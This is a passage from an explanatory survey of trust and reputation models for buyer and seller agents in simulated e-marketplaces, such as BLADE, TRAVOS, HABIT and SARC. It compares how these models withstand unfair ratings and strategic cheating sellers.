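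BLADE would use the liar's ratings. If each of the 15 ratings followed a good delivery, BLADE would learn that the liar almost always gives good deliveries a 0. A 0 for an unknown seller would then raise the seller's expected chance of a good delivery from 0.5 to about 0.55, and a 1 would lower it to about 0.37. The effect of a 0 is small because all five sellers are honest, so the buyer can't tell whether the liar inverts its ratings or gives everyone a 0 until it sees the liar's ratings of a few bad sellers.

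The buyer judges sellers similarly, combining its own ratings with those of its neighbours and giving less weight to old ratings and less trusted neighbours. Suppose the chosen neighbour has a trust value of 0.95 and has given an unfamiliar seller five good ratings in five successive time windows. Each counts as 0.93 of a rating. Reducing the ratings further for age gives the seller a trust value of 0.83, above the 0.7 threshold that Zhang and Cohen set for admission to the buyer's auction. The buyer then chooses the admitted seller with the best offer on price and features.

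The model assumes that buyers rate objective matters, such as whether the seller delivered what it promised. Zhang and Cohen left differences in taste to later work. They suggested that modelling evaluation functions, as BLADE does, might help with very inconsistent agents.

### Tests against BRS and TRAVOS

Zhang and Cohen simulated a market with 90 buyers over 60 days. Honest buyers became popular advisors, or "neighbours". In a test where sellers changed their behaviour, each honest buyer was a neighbour of about 14 others by the last day, while buyers that gave unfair ratings 20% of the time were neighbours of fewer than one on average. Buyers that chose their neighbours by trust earned more than those that chose at random, especially when lying was common.

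The comparison with BRS and TRAVOS measured how well each model distinguished honest advisors from dishonest ones. Zhang and Cohen's model did best at every share of dishonest buyers from 20% to 80%, and TRAVOS came second. BRS performed close to chance when half the buyers were dishonest, and much worse when most were.

Zhang (2011), in *Extensive Experimental Validation of a Personalized Approach for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, had reported the same ranking and examined why. TRAVOS did badly in the first ten days, when buyers had little experience with advisors, and it lost accuracy when sellers behaved honestly at first and cheated later. BRS had trouble even with large numbers of fair ratings. When hundreds of good ratings pushed a seller's estimate close to 1, BRS dropped the ratings of honest buyers who had made only one or two purchases, because so few ratings were not enough to support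 an estimate that high.

The good results with a dishonest majority depended on the choice of *w*. Zhang chose the weight that performed best in each setting, and when more than half the buyers were dishonest, the model used private reputation alone. At 40% dishonest buyers, it still used public reputation, and its performance dipped. A real buyer doesn't know how many others are lying, and Zhang left learning the right weight to future work. Zhang also tuned TRAVOS for its best results, so the comparison was even-handed, but a newcomer shouldn't expect the same performance without good settings.

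### Limiting the number of bidders

Zhang and Cohen also tested whether honest sellers earn more than dishonest ones. They simulated 90 sellers in three equal groups, which cheated in 0%, 25% or 75% of their sales. The honest sellers earned the most when each auction admitted only 6 bidders. When each auction admitted 30, the honest sellers made the most sales, but the cheats earned more.

Prices explain this. A product cost 8 to make and was worth 15 to the buyer. Suppose competition among 30 bidders pushes the price down to 8.5. An honest seller then earns 0.5 per sale, while one that takes the money and delivers nothing keeps 8.5, so the honest seller needs 17 times as many sales to earn as much. If having fewer bidders raises the price to 12, the honest seller earns 4 per sale and the dishonest one 12, so the honest seller needs only three times as many sales.

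Buyers pay higher prices in return for this honesty. Zhang and Cohen reported the sellers' profits but not the buyers' for these two simulations, so the results don't show whether buyers gain overall from the limit.

### When the majority has different tastes

Advisors that disagree with the majority get a lower public reputation, even if they are honest and share the buyer's tastes. In *Revisiting Public Reputation Calculation in a Personalized Trust Model* (2018), Cohen, Wang and Hu showed how this can harm a buyer, using an example with one seller of cheap goods, one seller of high-quality goods and five advisors. Three advisors want quality and two want low prices, and each has rated both sellers 64 times. Measured against the majority, the quality-seekers have a public reputation of 0.99 and the bargain-hunters 0.01. A new buyer that wants low prices therefore follows the wrong advisors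 and makes 54 unsatisfactory purchases before it switches sellers, by which time it is relying entirely on its private evidence.

Cohen and colleagues replaced the majority with clusters of advisors that rate sellers alike. Each cluster starts with a probability equal to its share of the advisors, here 0.6 and 0.4. The buyer picks a cluster at random with these probabilities and measures advisors' public reputation against that cluster's opinion. After a bad purchase, the buyer multiplies the chosen cluster's probability by about 0.74, so one bad purchase on the majority's advice lowers that cluster's probability from 0.6 to 0.44 and raises the other's to 0.56. Over 600 runs, the average number of bad purchases fell from 54 to 8.1.

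The revision is worse for buyers with majority tastes, who previously got the right advice from the start. They now sometimes pick the wrong cluster, so they receive about seven wrong trust ratings before their own experience takes over. The method also became unstable when sellers sometimes acted out of character. Cohen and colleagues then had the buyer always pick the most probable cluster, reward clusters for good purchases, and change the probabilities less as its private evidence grew. These changes made the method stable after an initial learning period.

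A BLADE buyer could in principle learn from all five advisors by discovering that praise from the quality-seekers signals high prices, but Cohen and colleagues did not test this. They warned that colluding agents may deliberately behave consistently before they cheat, and left the effect of such groups on cluster-based models to future work.

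## Tests against strategic cheaters and later models

The cheats in Tran and Cohen's simulations followed a fixed pattern under one identity, so the model also needed testing against strategies it was not designed to stop. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) ran such tests on five models, including Tran and Cohen's 2004 model.

### A market with three kinds of seller

Each simulation had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random in half their sales, and a third followed the strategy under test. The market ran for 1,000 days and offered 1,000 products, most of them cheap. Each buyer needed up to five products a day and found out only 14 days after paying whether the seller had cheated. Newcomers replaced the buyers and honest sellers who occasionally left.

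All sellers charged the same price for a given product. An honest seller kept 25% of it as profit, while a cheat delivered nothing and kept the whole price. A seller that always cheats therefore earns more than an honest one if its sales exceed a quarter of the honest seller's.

Besides the 2004 model, BRS and TRAVOS, Kerr and Cohen tested their own system, Trunits, and a 2002 model by Yu and Singh. In Yu and Singh's model, a buyer with too little experience of a seller asks its neighbours, which can refer it to their own neighbours. The model tracks how much evidence points to honesty, how much to dishonesty, and how much is inconclusive.

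Trunits restricts sellers instead of advising buyers. A seller must put up "trust units" in proportion to the value of each sale, and the market operator holds them until the buyer reports back. The seller earns more units if it was honest and loses the ones it put up if it cheated. If each dollar of sales requires one unit, a seller with 100 units can have $100 of sales in progress. If it cheats on a $60 sale, it can then sell only $40 worth at a time.

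### The attacks and their profits

Kerr and Cohen tried four strategies separately:

- **Reputation lag:** the seller is honest for 45 days, cheats for 15 while buyers are still waiting for their goods, and then moves to new accounts.
- **Value imbalance:** the seller is honest in small sales and cheats in large ones.
- **Re-entry:** the seller cheats every time and keeps replacing its accounts.
- **Proliferation:** the seller offers the same goods through many accounts. If it uses nine accounts and its only rival uses one, a buyer choosing at random among unknown sellers will pick it 90% of the time.

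In another test, each strategic seller ran all of these except proliferation at once, through separate accounts. The table shows the average cheater's profit over the last 500 days as a percentage of the average honest seller's. A figure above 100% means that cheating was more profitable than honesty.

| Strategy | 2004 model | BRS | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cheating | 121.9 | 62.9 | 57.6 | 82.4 | 0.0 |
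| Reputation lag | 138.7 | 59.2 | 73.8 | 269.7 | 101.2 |
| Value imbalance | 146.3 | 126.2 | 225.1 | 199.9 | 35.3 |
| Re-entry | 5,573.4 | 229.0 | 310.0 | 263.4 | 291.7 |
| Proliferation | 332.2 | 307.3 | 318.0 | 491.8 | 520.6 |
| Three strategies at once | 6,765.1 | 288.3 | 613.0 | 723.4 | 577.7 |

The proliferating sellers delivered their goods, so their profits came entirely from extra sales. The last row matters most for security because sellers using several strategies at once did not need to know which model the buyers were using. If a strategy failed, the accounts using it stopped selling, at no cost to the seller.

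The 2004 model was the only one under which even random cheating was profitable. Its buyers don't share information, so a seller that has cheated one buyer can go on to cheat the other 99. Reputation lag and value imbalance raised the profit only slightly.

### Why re-entry worked

Under the 2004 model, a new account starts with a rating of 0, which is higher than the rating of a seller the buyer has caught cheating, so a cheater gains by re-entering under a new account. Cheaters can also gain this way under BRS, which gives newcomers even odds of being honest, but buyers that pool their reports soon learn which sellers are honest and prefer them to newcomers.

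A buyer on its own made at most 5,000 purchases in the simulation, or fewer than seven per seller if spread evenly, so it would often have no trusted seller for the product it needed. The cheats made this worse by advertising everything, including goods they could not supply, while an honest seller offered at most ten products. Each purchase from a cheat was a lost chance to discover an honest seller, and whatever the buyer learned about the cheat became useless when the account closed.

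The 5,573.4% figure can mislead about the scale, because this percentage grows without limit as honest sellers' profits approach zero. Sales are easier to compare. For every $100 buyers spent with honest sellers or re-entering cheats, the cheats received about $93 under the 2004 model, $36 under BRS and $44 under TRAVOS.

TRAVOS did worse than BRS against all the strategic cheats, partly because all advisors in the simulation were honest and its discounting made buyers slow to accept their good information. Buyers that were already confident about a seller also didn't consult advisors, so they missed warnings that it had begun to cheat. Trunits stopped the random cheats completely, but it gave each new account starting units, so a seller could use them up and then open another account to get more.

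These conditions were unusually hard for the 2004 model, which was not designed for a market where sellers come and go or for such a variety of products. Two thirds of the sellers also cheated in some way. Each figure comes from a single run, although Kerr and Cohen reported that results were very consistent between runs. In other respects, the conditions favoured the models. Every buyer could hear from every other buyer, nobody lied about sellers, and the attackers used arbitrary settings without trying to improve them. BRS and TRAVOS might therefore do worse in practice. Kerr and Cohen did not test BLADE, but it also starts an unknown seller at even odds, so a cheat would probably benefit from re-entering there too.

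### Proofs and automated attacks

A model that fails against an attack in a simulation might still resist it if the model's settings were different. *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents* (Salehi-Abari and White, 2010) addressed this with proofs about a seller that cheats once, behaves well until it has regained the buyer's trust, and then cheats again.

For models based on the Beta formula, such as BRS and TRAVOS, a seller that wants to return to an expected chance of *T* needs

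*T* / (1 − *T*)

good sales after each cheat. If *T* is 0.8, it needs four, however often it has cheated before. With the profit margins in Kerr and Cohen's market, four honest sales and one dishonest one earn as much as eight honest sales. The proof applies to the basic formula, without the option in BRS of giving old ratings less weight.

Salehi-Abari and White proved a similar result for Yu and Singh's rule of 2000, from which Tran and Cohen developed theirs. With a gain factor of 0.1 and a penalty factor of 0.2, three good sales make up for each cheat. The proof does not cover Tran and Cohen's version, whose factors depend on the value of each purchase.

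Their remedy, called AER, permanently lowers the gain factor and raises the penalty factor after every cheat. With the same starting values and an adjustment rate of 0.1, a seller needs 4 good sales to recover from its first cheat, 8 from its second and 15 from its third. This makes repeated cheating under one name less attractive. But a new account would presumably start with the original factors, so AER does not solve the problem of re-entry.

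Kerr and Cohen had designed their attacks by hand. In 2019, Güneş, Tran-Thanh and Norman used a program to search for attacks in *Identifying Vulnerabilities in Trust and Reputation Systems*. The attacker controlled 2 of 20 advisors and tried to raise one seller's position in a ranking of 20 by adding a limited number of false ratings. After trying only 1% of the possible combinations, the program raised the seller by at least two places on average against BRS, TRAVOS, HABIT (a later model described below) and EigenTrust, a reputation system for file-sharing networks. The most effective attacks combined ratings of the attacker's own seller with ratings of its rivals. Several of the systems resisted the attacks less well than a plain average of all ratings. This was a worst case, since the attacker could see all the ratings and knew which system was in use.

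### HABIT and the limits of BLADE

Later researchers used BLADE as a benchmark for their own ways of reinterpreting ratings. In 2012, Teacy and colleagues, some of whom had also developed TRAVOS, published one such model, HABIT (Hierarchical and Bayesian Inferred Trust). In their simulations, a buyer had to predict the value of dealing with an unfamiliar seller from one advisor's reports. The buyer could learn to interpret those reports by comparing them with its own experience of up to 250 other sellers. When the advisor was reliable, HABIT was at least as accurate as BLADE, and with plenty of evidence its average error was as little as half of BLADE's.

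The difference comes from what each model compares. BLADE is designed to learn which rating an advisor gives after a particular kind of delivery, but the buyer and the advisor never see the same delivery. This hardly matters if a seller is consistent, because both have had much the same experience. But if a seller is late half the time and an honest advisor reports "satisfied" half the time, BLADE cannot distinguish that advisor from one that inverts its ratings or picks them at random.

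HABIT compares overall patterns, so it can learn as much from an erratic seller as from a consistent one. If a seller with 50% "satisfied" reports from this advisor turned out to be punctual half the time, HABIT records this and can use it when another seller has similar reports.

In a test where half of the advisor's reported observations were random, BLADE did no better than a buyer that ignored all the evidence, while HABIT still improved with more data. BLADE generally needed less data than HABIT to reach its best accuracy, but its best accuracy was lower. HABIT's accuracy depends on its starting assumptions. When an advisor reported many random observations and the buyer had little to check them against, one version of HABIT that began with no scepticism about advisors did worse than ignoring the evidence.

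HABIT can also judge a newcomer by how similar sellers have behaved, which partly addresses re-entry. If most new accounts belong to cheats, the buyer learns to expect cheating from new accounts, which also hurts honest newcomers. The experiments did not include sellers that re-entered on purpose.

Unlike BLADE, HABIT can work directly with continuous quantities such as delivery times. Teacy and colleagues tested this on the response times of 50 real web servers, which they measured every minute for three to four days from three computers in Southampton and one in rural Ireland. Reports from another computer in Southampton let HABIT predict an unfamiliar server's response time almost perfectly, but reports from Ireland helped less. The servers' response times varied little, which made the task easier. HABIT as tested assumes that behaviour doesn't change, whereas BLADE gives old evidence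 less weight over time.

### Buyers with different tastes

The SARC model (2012), which Jie Zhang helped to develop after leaving Cohen's group, deals with buyers' tastes more directly. Each buyer first writes a few detailed reviews that give ratings along with objective facts about the purchases, such as price and processor speed. The buyer's agent learns how the ratings relate to these facts and shares the result with other agents. It also learns how much each fact matters to the buyer, but keeps this private. When another buyer rates a seller, the agent estimates the facts of that purchase and then works out how its own buyer would have rated them.

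Fang and colleagues simulated 200 buyers with different tastes and 50 sellers of computers. SARC estimated sellers' reputations more accurately than BLADE and TRAVOS, and about six detailed reviews from each buyer were enough. When none of the product's features could be described objectively, BLADE was slightly more accurate than SARC.

SARC's advantage was largest when the buyer and its advisors had few sellers in common, because SARC can learn from purchases from any seller. BLADE also did worse than TRAVOS once more than half of the advisors inverted their ratings. Inverted ratings had not hurt BLADE's performance in its original tests, probably because the buyer there shared all its sellers with its advisors.

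HABIT and SARC both beat BLADE in markets their own designers had built. In *Reputation assessment* (2018), Taylor, Barakat and colleagues compared BLADE and HABIT with simpler methods in a market of 20 buyers and 100 sellers. Each agent had a 5% chance of being replaced in every round, and buyers differed in how good a purchase had to be to satisfy them. The table shows the average value of a purchase, which was about 0.5 for a buyer choosing at random.

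| Advisors | Own experience only | Pooling | Discounting | BLADE | HABIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 0.73 | 1.28 | 1.29 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Half invert their ratings | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| Half give random ratings | 0.67 | 1.04 | 1.14 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Half run down some sellers | 0.68 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.01 | 1.07 |

BLADE and HABIT clearly outperformed discounting when half the advisors inverted their ratings, but did worse than discounting in every other case. Agents stayed in this market for only about 20 rounds on average, which left little time to learn how each advisor rated. HABIT's lead over BLADE also nearly disappeared, probably for the same reason.

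### How much a dishonest rating reveals

Reinterpreting a rating can recover only the information it still contains. Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016), in *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?*, measured that information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A rating that is true half the time carries no information, while one that is true 90% of the time carries about 0.53 bits. A rating that is true 10% of the time carries the same amount, as long as the buyer knows to invert it.

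The most harmful liars therefore sometimes tell the truth. Suppose 20% of advisors are honest and the buyer cannot check past ratings. If the other 80% tell the truth 37.5% of the time, exactly half of all ratings are true, and the buyer learns nothing from them. If more than half of the advisors are honest, the liars cannot remove all the information from the ratings.

Checking past ratings helps the buyer a great deal. If a buyer checks perfectly, liars can hide all the information in ten ratings from one advisor only if at most 1 in 1,024 advisors is honest. Such a buyer loses at most one bit out of ten when an advisor earns trust with honest ratings and then starts lying.

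That result offers limited reassurance about advisors that lie only for an accomplice, because it counts every rating equally, while a colluder can save its lie for an expensive purchase. To extract all the information, the buyer must also know the liars' strategy, which a real buyer would have to learn.

### Deciding whether to ask

All these models are ways to decide what to believe after the ratings have arrived. *The Advisor-POMDP* (Regan, Cohen and Poupart, 2005) addresses the earlier decision of whether to consult another advisor or buy now. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a method for planning a series of actions when the agent cannot directly observe the state of the world. Here the hidden state is each seller's quality. Asking an advisor carries a small penalty, a satisfactory purchase brings a large reward, and an unsatisfactory one brings a large loss.

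Suppose a good purchase is worth 10 and a bad one −10. Seller A satisfies buyers 60% of the time, so buying from A is worth 2 on average. Seller B satisfies them either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal probability, so buying from B without advice is worth 0 on average. If a fully reliable advisor charges 0.5 to say which kind of seller B is, the buyer can choose B when it is good, for an average of 8, and A otherwise. Asking first is worth (8 + 2)/2 − 0.5, or 4.5, which is more than the 2 from buying from A without asking, so the buyer should ask.

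Regan and colleagues illustrated their method with two sellers, each with a low, medium or high reputation. The buyer consults two advisors before it is confident enough to buy from the second seller. But the published probabilities don't match the paper's formula. After the first answer, the paper gives a 42% probability that the first seller's reputation is medium and the second's is high. The formula gives more than 95%, so the second question would have added little.

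The main obstacle is the amount of computation. With three reputation levels, there are 9 possible combinations for two sellers, 59,049 for 10, and about 3.5 billion for 20. Regan and colleagues suggested algorithms that might compress the problem, but left implementing and testing them to future work.
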